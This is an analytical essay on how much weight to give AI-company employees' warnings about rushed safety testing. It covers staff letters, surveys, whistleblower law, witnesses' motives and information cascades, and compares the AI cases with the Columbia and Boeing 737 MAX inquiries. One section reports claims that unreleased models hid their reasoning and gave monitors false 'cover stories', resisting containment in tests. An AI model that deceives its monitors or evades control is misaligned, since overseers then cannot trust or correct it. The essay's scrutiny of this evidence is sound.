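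### The letter that nearly everyone signed

A far higher share of OpenAI's staff signed a letter in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. By the arithmetic used for the July 2026 letter, over 90% of the company wanted Altman back and fewer than 10% stayed silent.

That result depends on people signing only what they believe, so that b is zero. In November 2023, b was almost certainly not zero. A sale of employees' shares was pending, and its value depended on the company surviving the week. As more people signed, those who hadn't became conspicuous, and they might soon be working for Altman after declining to support him. Ilya Sutskever signed even though he had voted to remove Altman.

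The letter wasn't about speed, either. Miles Brundage signed it early and left a year later, saying that no frontier developer was ready for AGI. People can want their chief executive back, or their shares to keep their value, and still think the company is moving too fast. Comparing the 90% from 2023 with the 3.3% from 2026 therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's staff are overwhelmingly happy with the pace.

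### Surveys of staff

A survey could avoid most of these problems if it sampled employees at random, most of them answered, and they trusted that nobody could trace their replies. The surveys so far fall well short of these conditions.

A survey by Movchan Agency, which Mousicos (2026) covered in October in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, found that 82% of "AI workers" had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing equity or vesting.

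The reasons are believable and match what former employees have described, but the 82% figure is much harder to use. It groups people who think a chatbot gets too many dates wrong with people who think it could help build a weapon. "AI workers" is also a far wider group than the staff of frontier developers. Before applying the figure to OpenAI or Anthropic, we would need to know how many respondents worked there and how the agency found them. People who had kept quiet about a concern may also have been more likely to take the survey.

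AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for employee protections in AI, has designed a survey for the right population, since any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The questions cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them and how their company evaluates concerns. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey, and respondents don't have to name their employer.

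Anonymity makes it harder to know who is answering. AIWI tries to address this by recruiting through known routes, asking trivia that only an insider would know and removing contradictory answers. These checks could show that respondents work at a frontier developer, but not that they are typical, because people choose whether to take part and those with a complaint have more reason to spend fifteen minutes on it. AIWI plans to publish a report but says it won't compare companies, so the results are unlikely to show whether the gaps between companies in the July signatures reflect real differences in opinion.

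Other surveys cover different people or questions. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. That shows the worry is common in the field, but not how common it is at a given company. GovAI's *Broad Expert Consensus for Many AGI Safety and Governance Practices* asked experts what companies building AGI should do, rather than what they were doing. Researchers at the University of Manchester found that workplace culture kept AI engineers from acting on ethical risks they recognised. The researchers weren't studying frontier developers specifically, and now plan a larger survey.

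The companies are best placed to survey their employees properly, because they have a complete list of their staff. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the companies' published safety rules, found that xAI's were unusual in mentioning employee surveys. But xAI proposed to ask staff for their views on future developments in AI, such as gains in capability, and not whether they had enough time to test a model.

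### Whom the new protections cover

The law has changed since OpenAI's exit agreements came to light, mostly in ways that help people report privately. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

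The California law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes the testers who would know whether a company had cut its checks short. It may not include a pretraining researcher such as Coxon, or an assistant who saw the email that moved a launch date. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking, but moving a launch date isn't illegal.

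SB 53 also protects employees who report danger better than those who report rushed testing. Many of the OpenAI employees who objected to GPT-4o's single week of testing expected the model to pass, so they couldn't honestly have reported a substantial danger. They might have been able to report a violation instead, because the act penalises a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. A tester could report the company for skipping a test that the framework requires. But if the framework doesn't say how long the test should take, cutting it from three weeks to five days may not violate it.

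Lawyers were arguing about this standard before the act passed. In comments on a draft of California's expert report on frontier AI, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) recommended protecting people who disclose a substantial risk to public safety, even when the developer has broken no law or internal company policy. That would protect someone who reports a danger that no law covers, but not someone who reports only a rushed schedule.

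The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), said a central question was whether protections should extend beyond employees to people such as contractors. This matters particularly for safety testing, because companies rely on outside testers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, and many of those testers would know how much time they had to do the tests.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect whistleblowers, including contractors and former employees, and stop companies from using contracts to waive those protections. The European Union's AI Act also protects whistleblowers. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing such protections on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets.

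The companies' own whistleblowing policies have improved unevenly. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked about them that November, OpenAI pointed to its published policy. Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but hadn't made them public, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that Anthropic intended to publish its policy, and that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company against the complaint. OpenAI has since updated its policy. The Information reported that one company, which it didn't name, responded to AIWI's campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

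xAI's safety framework promises that employees can report breaches of it anonymously without retaliation, and can go to government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". A hurried test is rarely an imminent threat, so an xAI employee who saw one might have to rely on the internal channel. None of these laws or policies gives much protection to someone who takes a concern about a schedule to a reporter. If they work as intended, regulators and boards will learn more about rushed testing, while the public may go on hearing mainly from people who have already left.

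## How far the witnesses can be relied on: motives and independence

People who have left an AI company can speak more freely than those still working there, but leaving doesn't make them neutral. Many still own shares in the company, and several have joined a competitor or now make a living by raising concerns about AI. They also aren't fully independent of one another. Former colleagues have often read the same documents and heard the same rumours, so agreement among twenty of them may be little stronger as evidence than agreement between two.

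### What the witnesses gave up and gained

Daniel Kokotajlo took the largest financial risk on record. When he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement in 2024, he expected to lose shares that he thought made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Time put their value at about $2 million. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take the shares, so he may have kept the money, but the evidence of his motives is what he expected when he refused. He said he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future and wasn't yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still bound him, so he could give opinions but not describe everything he had seen.

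Kokotajlo has since founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and his reputation now depends partly on AI developing quickly and proving dangerous. That could have influenced what he has said since then, but it can't explain why he risked his shares, because he did so before the group existed.

Jacob Coxon's sacrifice was smaller in one respect, since he gave up shares he hadn't yet earned. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any shares vest, and he left after four, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. A writer at Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that he was willing to lose money for his views. Nolan reported that Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, so the shares might soon have been worth a lot. The Next Web reported that he was also leaving the industry, so he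 gave up the salary too.

However, Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. If the shares affected what he said at all, they gave him a reason to say less. He accused both companies, later said that Anthropic was much more responsible than OpenAI, and suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would probably make his shares less valuable.

Shares may keep other former employees quiet. A researcher named Ho, who had left OpenAI and just started a company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI shares were a "huge proportion of my net worth". He didn't say the shares affected what he was willing to say, but a former employee with locked-up shares would lose money if the public turned against OpenAI.

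Jan Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of publicly criticising OpenAI. Fortune (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic to recruit, in which case his criticism was useful to his next employer. If he was already negotiating with Anthropic when he made it, he had a reason to make OpenAI look bad. But someone who sincerely believed that OpenAI neglected safety would also have wanted to work at the company with the best reputation for safety. Because the move fits both explanations, it is weak evidence for either.

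Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, a competitor to OpenAI, in June 2024 and promised to insulate its safety work from short-term commercial pressure. The promise sounds like a criticism of OpenAI, but it is weak testimony because it is also the startup's main selling point.

Leopold Aschenbrenner has a grievance as well as a financial interest. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him, reportedly for leaking (Fortune, 2024). He says the trouble began when he gave the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security. He then published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting AGI by about 2027, and started an investment fund of the same name that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. The fund gives him a reason to talk up the speed of AI progress, but he gains nothing obvious from claiming that OpenAI had poor security. William Saunders, who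 worked on the same team, made a similar complaint under oath.

Miles Brundage later founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, and such a group has more work if people don't trust companies to check themselves. But he had been arguing for outside scrutiny since at least 2020, while he still worked at OpenAI, so his belief in it seems to have led him to found the nonprofit.

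#### Executives preparing to sell shares

Executives have much more money at stake than most researchers, and they have usually lost less by giving warnings. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale in June 2026, and the following month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which didn't oblige him to slow anything down. When he largely sided with Coxon in public that September, paddo wrote that the remark "cost nothing and changed nothing", and pointed out that Amodei's essay, published the day before, ruled out halting training.

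Anthropic later delayed its next model, which is better evidence that he meant what he said. But the shares rose on the news, so the delay may not have hurt him personally.

A company that sells shares to the public must also tell investors about the risks it faces, and Nolan noted that for these two companies these might include existential risks. Statements in such a document are normally strong evidence because lying in one can have serious legal consequences, but a mention of human extinction may not show that the company takes that risk seriously. Shareholders sue over risks that a company left out, and hardly ever over a listed risk that never happened, so lawyers list almost everything.

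Employees can also make statements that require them to give nothing up. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), which collected posts by AI researchers that week, asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once Anthropic's share sale had made them rich. He may well be sincere, but nobody had offered him that trade.

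### Why a sacrifice shows sincerity and not accuracy

Suppose 2% of researchers who are frightened of AI would give up valuable shares to say so, but only 0.1% of those who aren't would do the same. If someone gives up their shares, the odds that they are frightened rise twentyfold. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains why Kokotajlo and Coxon are easy to believe about their own motives.

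A researcher's sacrifice is evidence that AI is dangerous only if researchers are more likely to be frightened when the danger is real. If they would be just as frightened either way, perhaps because everyone around them is, we can learn a lot about them from the sacrifice but not whether AI is dangerous.

People have made large sacrifices for beliefs that turned out to be false. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on posters warning that the world would end on 21 May. He was clearly sincere, though he had far less evidence than an AI researcher does.

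The prospect of losing $2 million may make a witness check facts more carefully. The people who give up the most also tend to have the strongest convictions. A colleague who had doubts about OpenAI but was less sure than Kokotajlo might have signed the agreement anyway.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, wrote in Interconnects that Coxon was "acting genuinely and with good intentions", but that the chance of complete extinction was too low to be worth discussing. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, questioned Coxon's knowledge, not his motives. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes his surprise that Coxon could be so definite after "six weeks on the job". That objection is fair for what Coxon said about Anthropic, but much less so for what he said about OpenAI.

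Some critics were suspicious because Coxon had planned his announcement. According to paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert suspected that Coxon had asked safety groups for help in advance, but he considered this normal. Someone who gives up shares to be heard will naturally try to reach a large audience, so the planning isn't a reason to doubt his sincerity.

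Researchers' sincerity is a better reason to trust their reports of their own feelings of rivalry than to trust their forecasts of how machines that nobody has built will behave.

### Research on corporate whistleblowers

Economists have studied whether employees who report wrongdoing are worth listening to, mostly in fraud cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, excluded those that courts had dismissed or companies had settled for small sums, and identified who had revealed each fraud.

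Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator responsible for catching them. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly as a result.

The researchers also found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, but only 14% in industries where whistleblowers could rarely earn a reward. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers, which matters most in health care because the government is a major customer there. The money seems to have encouraged people to report real frauds, so it would be a mistake to dismiss Leike or Brundage because their criticism suited a later career.

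The study can't show how often whistleblowers are right, because the researchers removed the weak cases. An employee who accused an honest company of fraud wouldn't appear in the sample.

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, come closer to answering that question. They obtained records of more than a million internal reports at roughly a thousand publicly traded American firms from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other companies. Firms with one standard deviation more reports (a fairly large difference) had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over the next three years.

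One explanation for why firms with more internal complaints get sued less is that managers learned about problems in time to fix them. Another is that well-run firms both encourage complaints and get sued less, and comparing firms can't fully separate the two explanations. Either way, a lot of internal complaints isn't a sign of an unusually bad company.

Stubben and Welch found that managers were nearly 50% more likely to substantiate second-hand reports than first-hand ones, even though courts prefer witnesses who saw things for themselves. First-hand reports are often about the employee's own treatment, which is hard to prove, while someone who passes on a colleague's story may do so only when it seems credible. This finding is a reason not to dismiss Kokotajlo's second-hand account of the GPT-4 test in India, part of which Microsoft reportedly confirmed later.

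NAVEX's annual reports give a rough idea of how often complaints are accurate. In recent years, investigators have typically substantiated somewhat over 40% of the complaints they looked into. Some of the rest may also have been true, because investigators can fail to find evidence of something that happened.

#### What carries over when no law was broken

Fraud has a legal definition, and a court or an investigator can eventually decide whether it took place. Shortening a voluntary safety test is usually legal, so there may never be a ruling on it. The research can still help with complaints that a company ignored its own written rules, such as the allegation that Microsoft tested GPT-4 without the joint safety board's approval. A hotline investigator could check for that approval much as they would check for a missing signature on an expense claim.

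It is much less useful for the claim that "testing was rushed", since someone must first decide how long the testing should have taken. It is almost useless for warnings that future AI could kill everyone, because no investigator can substantiate an event that hasn't happened. The 40% figure does not estimate the chance that Coxon is right.

### The colleagues who backed Coxon

Agreement from current employees can make a vague complaint more credible. Coxon got that support unusually fast. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied less than 90 minutes after the thread began. The Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that two current employees agreed with him on 9 September. By the next day at least five had spoken, along with one from OpenAI and a former Google DeepMind researcher.

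Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote the most detailed reply. He said that developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them, and that the plan, "insofar as there is a plan", is to build AIs that can align their successors better than people can align today's. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down" and that a slowdown was the intent of the July letter, which he had signed. Not every signer wanted a slowdown, so Marks may have been describing his own reasons more than the other signers'.

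The replies confirm different parts of the thread:

| Who replied | Employer | What they confirmed | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Staff believe AI could kill everyone | Thinks Anthropic is "trying its best" |
| Samuel Marks | Anthropic | The same belief; developers continue because of commercial incentives and a perceived race | Names no decision that a rival influenced |
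| Joe Benton | Anthropic | The account is "broadly accurate" | Doesn't say which parts |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | The view is common among peers, and nobody has a viable plan for self-improving AI | Describes opinions, not events |
| Drake Thomas | Anthropic | Colleagues are frightened and not marketing | The same |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | The pace is "frankly terrifying" | Gives no probability of extinction |
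| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone | Describes opinions, not events |

Together, the witnesses give good support to Coxon's claim that people building AI are afraid of it. They come from three companies and are reporting what they and their colleagues believe, which they are well placed to know. Marks also backs the claim that staff feel rivalry. Nobody said that Anthropic or OpenAI had shortened a safety test, but Coxon hadn't claimed to have seen that either.

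His accusation that neither company was acting responsibly got much less support. Benton's phrase might be broad enough to include it. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic was trying its best is evidence against it, although a company can try its best at something it shouldn't be doing. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that Hubinger also clarified that he considered today's models low risk and was worried about future systems that improve themselves. Hubinger's "Jacob is correct" referred to what people at the company believe, but many readers probably took it as an endorsement of the whole thread.

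### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November Axios published Mills's *AI employees sound alarm* (2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates" at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that many employees at both companies no longer believed their company's models could be safely released.

The sources said recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. They said the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false "cover story". One researcher, the only source Mills quoted at length, expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and that many current safety methods would then stop working.

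Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. People inside and outside the companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models only for internal use.

In the report, researchers and employees with direct knowledge of what releasing the models would mean also said they feared that the companies' executives would choose profits over safety. "Multiple" employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

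Mills named none of the sources and didn't say how many worked at each company or how many had used the models themselves. It is also unclear how many sources made each statement, so the fear about profits might come from twenty people or three. The report doesn't identify the models or describe a particular test that went wrong, and some of its explanations of how models cheat are in Mills's own words, with no source.

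Neither company denied the story. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the idea of keeping models private by saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins during training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and gave the delay to its next model as an example. The replies make it more believable that the debates are real, but they don't confirm that anyone has lost control of a model.

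The report is weaker evidence of race pressure than its headline suggests. The sources fear that executives might choose to release the models, but the companies were still holding them back at the time of the report. The sources don't say that a rival had set a release date, and their fear is about profit, which could tempt even a company without competitors. The report does add recent testimony that the danger may be growing, from people who had apparently learned about models that outsiders can't examine.

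Mills also cited supportive public statements, including one by Hubinger that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Hubinger evidently agreed with that sentence, but he was quoting it from Amodei's September essay, so the two men's statements are not independent evidence.

### Cascades

People can repeat each other on a much larger scale. In what economists call an information cascade, people sensibly ignore their own knowledge because so many others appear to disagree.

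Suppose ten researchers say in turn whether they think a model is dangerous. The odds are even beforehand, and each researcher has privately made one observation, which is right two times out of three. The first says the model is dangerous, and so does the second, whose observation agrees. The third saw something reassuring, but two observations outweigh one, so the third also says "dangerous". Everyone afterwards reasons the same way.

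All ten now agree, but only two of their observations affected the result. The odds that they are right are 4 to 1, so they will be wrong one time in five. If all ten had written down "dangerous" as their own observation before hearing from anyone else, the odds would be 1,024 to 1.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described a related process, the availability cascade, in 1999. The more often people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. Some people also go along with it to avoid disapproval. Lichtenberg, who applied the idea to Coxon, stressed that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

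Sometimes the opposite happens, and people reveal what they had believed all along. Kuran studied this too, to explain revolutions that nobody saw coming. Suppose ten researchers are all frightened, but they differ in how many others must say so before they will. One is willing to go first, another needs one person to have spoken, another needs two, and so on up to nine. All ten end up speaking. If the researcher who needed one person needs two instead, the first researcher still speaks, but nobody follows. The public then hears from one person instead of ten, although everyone's beliefs about AI are the same in both cases.

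According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz thought this happened after Coxon resigned and called it a "preference cascade". The evidence mostly supports him. Marks had signed the July letter, Wolfe had published a worried comment with it, and Turner's job had been to work out how to stop AI from killing people. The fear also predates the thread. Nolan reported that in the 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe when asked specifically about humans losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is close to that, though he was answering a slightly different question.

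The order of the replies also matters, because the later ones carried less risk. Hubinger posted before he could have known how the public or his employer would react. Wang and Thomas posted many hours later, when the head of alignment science had already agreed with Coxon and suffered no visible consequences.

But people who reveal an old belief may have picked it up from each other. Lambert argued that staff at the leading companies, and especially Anthropic, work in an atmosphere of "religious energy" that is bound to distort their view of technical progress. If he's right, Coxon's colleagues may all have absorbed the same mistake years earlier, even if they didn't copy him that week. Lambert's own evidence is that his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic generally agree with him, and they could have influenced each other in the same way.

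### How many independent witnesses is that?

Statisticians have a formula for how much information overlapping sources provide. Suppose n people each estimate something, such as the chance that a company will lose control of a model. Their errors are equally large on average, with variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. When ρ is 0, one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and when ρ is 1, everyone makes the same error.

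The variance of their average estimate is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, while the average of m fully independent people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of witnesses:

**m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

For 24 sources, the smallest number that "two dozen" could mean, a correlation of 0.5 gives 24/12.5, or about 2. A correlation of 0.1 gives 24/3.3, or about 7. More sources don't help as much as one might expect:

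| Sources | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 24 | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent witnesses never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their accounts, however many people speak. If the correlation is 0.5, a thousand sources provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

Nobody knows ρ for the people who spoke to Mills. To measure it, we would need to compare their accounts with the truth about unreleased models, which is what we're trying to find out. ρ also concerns shared errors, not agreement. Two testers who both correctly report that a test took five days agree, but they may have no errors in common.

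Drawing sources from more employers would lower the correlation between them. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between colleagues and 0.1 between people at different companies. Then 24 sources from one company are equivalent to about 1.9 independent sources, 12 from each of two companies to about 3.1, and six from each of four companies to about 4.5. But the companies aren't entirely separate, because researchers often move between them. Coxon, Leike and Wang have all worked at more than one.

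The evidence is also stronger when witnesses come from different teams. Leike, Saunders and Aschenbrenner all worked on Superalignment and probably formed their views of OpenAI partly by talking to one another. Testimony from a security engineer and a product manager who had never met them would add more evidence than testimony from another member of the same team.

The third is first-hand knowledge of events. Researchers who have read the same essays about superintelligence can easily make the same forecasting error, but they are much less likely to invent the same launch date or the same refused request for more time unless they have compared stories. The number of witnesses hardly matters if a source has a document that proves the account.

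Reports in different publications may rely on the same witnesses. The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal and Fortune all used anonymous sources in their reporting on the testing of GPT-4o, and some of the same people may have spoken to all three. The evidence about GPT-4o is stronger because OpenAI's defenders also conceded that the schedule was tight. If two witnesses' errors tend to run in opposite directions, as a critic's and a defender's might, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is negative. Two witnesses count as 2/(1 + ρ) independent ones, which is four when ρ is −0.5.

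## How schedule pressure was established at NASA and Boeing, and what AI companies lack

More testimony from AI researchers who have heard the same stories would do little to settle whether companies cut safety work to meet launch dates. Investigators faced a similar difficulty after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX planes in 2018 and 2019, because employees complained of pressure and managers denied it or played it down. The investigators established more than reporters have about AI companies, mainly because they could read charts, emails and minutes written before the accidents.

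### Columbia, 2003

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. The inquiry had 13 board members and about 120 investigators and lasted nearly seven months, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Synopsis*.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) recounts that several NASA employees told investigators about schedule pressure without prompting, and all of them mentioned the same date, 19 February 2004. NASA planned to launch Node 2 that day, the section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station. Columbia's last flight had nothing to do with the station and took off more than a year before that date.

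NASA's deadline came from a 2001 cost-saving plan. Managers thought it was realistic at the time and assumed they could move it if they had to. But the space station was over budget, and NASA risked losing White House and congressional support if it missed the deadline. By late summer 2002, other flights had slipped but the deadline had not changed, which left ten flights to launch in less than 16 months.

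When the board asked whether there was undue pressure to hold the date, various senior managers gave a definite "no". But the workforce described considerable pressure, and some people were becoming worried about safety. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that managers denied the pressure "to a person" and workers reported it "to a person".

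With AI companies, outsiders usually have to stop there. The board went on to compare the two accounts with NASA's records:

- Every month the managers of the shuttle and station programmes briefed NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe. The days of margin left before the Node 2 launch typically took up more than half of their slides.
- An email of 20 September 2002 moved four other launches and noted that the Node 2 launch "remains 2/19/04".
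- Charts from December 2002 listed what managers had done to win back time, including reducing structural inspections on the shuttle and the scope of testing on the station.
- A summary slide from the same month put the most probable launch date between 19 March and 19 April, but kept the target at 19 February.

The board decided that "the weight of evidence supports the workforce view". The summary slide is especially strong evidence, because managers had written down that they expected to miss the date and were still holding everyone to it. The charts are even more useful for thinking about AI companies, because they list a cut to testing next to the date it was meant to protect. Nothing comparable has become public about GPT-4o.

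Other evidence was more ambiguous. NASA headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to 19 February, which employees found amusing because they didn't believe anyone could meet the date. In a transcript published by SpaceRef, board member Steven Wallace conceded that someone might ask what was wrong with a screensaver, but he thought there was a line between building morale and "another subtle form of pressure".

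The board was much more careful about whether the pressure had contributed to the accident. In October 2002, foam from another shuttle's fuel tank struck a booster. Managers had classed every previous known foam loss from that part of the tank as an anomaly, but they made this one an "action", due after the next launch. The board concluded that the commitment to the date had influenced many decisions before Columbia's flight, and "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both this foam strike and Columbia's.

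So the board was confident that the pressure existed and that NASA had skipped or deferred some tests because of it, but tentative about whether this had contributed to the loss of Columbia, even though it had thousands of pages of records and an actual accident to investigate. AI researchers who say that racing has made future systems more dangerous make the same kind of causal claim with far less evidence.

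The schedule pressure on NASA came from budgets and politicians, not from a race. The board pointed out that competition with the Soviet Union had ended more than a decade earlier and that NASA had struggled to get money ever since.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists production pressure first among five themes and attributes it to competition with Airbus's A320neo.

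During its 18-month investigation, the committee held five hearings, conducted two dozen official interviews and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report and judged Boeing's leaders more harshly than the Columbia board judged NASA's, so the documents deserve more weight than the staff's characterizations.

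According to one of those documents, a Boeing presentation from July 2012, the company cut 2,000 hours from the MAX's avionics regression testing, which checks that changes haven't broken electronics that used to work. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours of work on an engineering simulator. The cuts were made to save money, though, not to meet a launch date. Accounts of AI testing almost never include figures like these.

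In minutes from June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They warned that presenting it as new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They did not write these minutes to persuade Congress.

The committee also interviewed Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer. Leverkuhn said he had wanted countdown clocks in the conference room as an "excitement generator", but acknowledged that they also reminded staff of the schedule. Teal remembered the clock as a way to keep everyone on schedule. After the first flight, Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to the schedule. The clock, like NASA's screensaver, would prove little on its own, but the reward shows that Boeing valued meeting the schedule.

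#### Ed Pierson's warnings

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the Renton, Washington, factory where Boeing assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018, as Boeing was raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52, he emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme. He wrote that 38 unfinished planes were standing outside, that the workforce was exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading people to bypass established processes. "All my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, and recommended a temporary shutdown.

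Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule. It took more than five weeks to arrange a meeting. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would stop work in such conditions, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Pierson retired early that August. After the first crash, he wrote to Boeing's chief executive, its lawyers and its board. The second crash came less than three weeks after his first letter to the board.

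Pierson is a much stronger witness than most people who have left AI companies, because he complained in writing while he still worked at Boeing and named the factory, the problem and the remedy. The committee could compare his account with Campbell's replies and with press reports that the plant was tens of thousands of jobs behind schedule. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, confirmed to the committee that the company hadn't changed the production rate in response.

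Even so, the committee wrote that it had no evidence the production problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash. His factory assembled the planes, while MCAS was a design fault. Someone who hears only that a manager warned of danger and that two planes then crashed will probably assume he predicted the cause. If an AI system causes a disaster, people will be tempted to read Jacob Coxon's thread the same way.

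#### The survey of safety staff

Boeing lets some employees certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, much as AI companies rely on their own staff to test models. In November 2016, at the height of this work on the MAX, Boeing surveyed these employees about undue pressure, and more than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived such pressure, or about 200 people if all 520 answered the question, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. Twenty-nine percent of respondents worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents named schedule pressure, heavy workloads and the conflict between their two roles among the sources.

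The survey covered staff working on a range of airliners, so it can't show how much of the pressure came from the MAX. Bloomberg reported that the committee got it from an individual rather than through Boeing's formal production of documents. Even investigators who can request hundreds of thousands of pages may need a whistleblower to get the most useful ones.

When Muilenburg was asked about the 39%, he emphasised that 97% of employees understood how to report undue pressure. Both figures could be right, since employees can know how to report pressure and still be afraid to do it.

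Later surveys are better documented. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* gives the number of people Boeing asked as well as the number who replied. The FAA had its own staff surveyed too, and AVweb's *Survey Says FAA Inspectors Feel Pressure To Accommodate Business* gives the response rate. The last column below applies the worst-case bounds used earlier for the July 2026 letter:

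| Survey | People asked | Replied | Complaint | Share of replies | Possible share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2019 | About 1,000 | 60% | Met interference | 40.1% | 24% to 64% |
| Boeing, 2022 | About 1,000 | 71% | Met interference | 13.9% | 10% to 39% |
| FAA, published 2020 | 7,000 | 25% | Safety concerns won't be addressed | 49% | 12% to 87% |

Boeing's ranges are much narrower than those for the letter because a survey, unlike a letter, also records the people who say no. But the two Boeing ranges overlap, so part of the apparent improvement could be due to who replied. Another difference is that Boeing ran the earlier survey itself, while an outside firm ran the 2022 one.

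### What the investigators had

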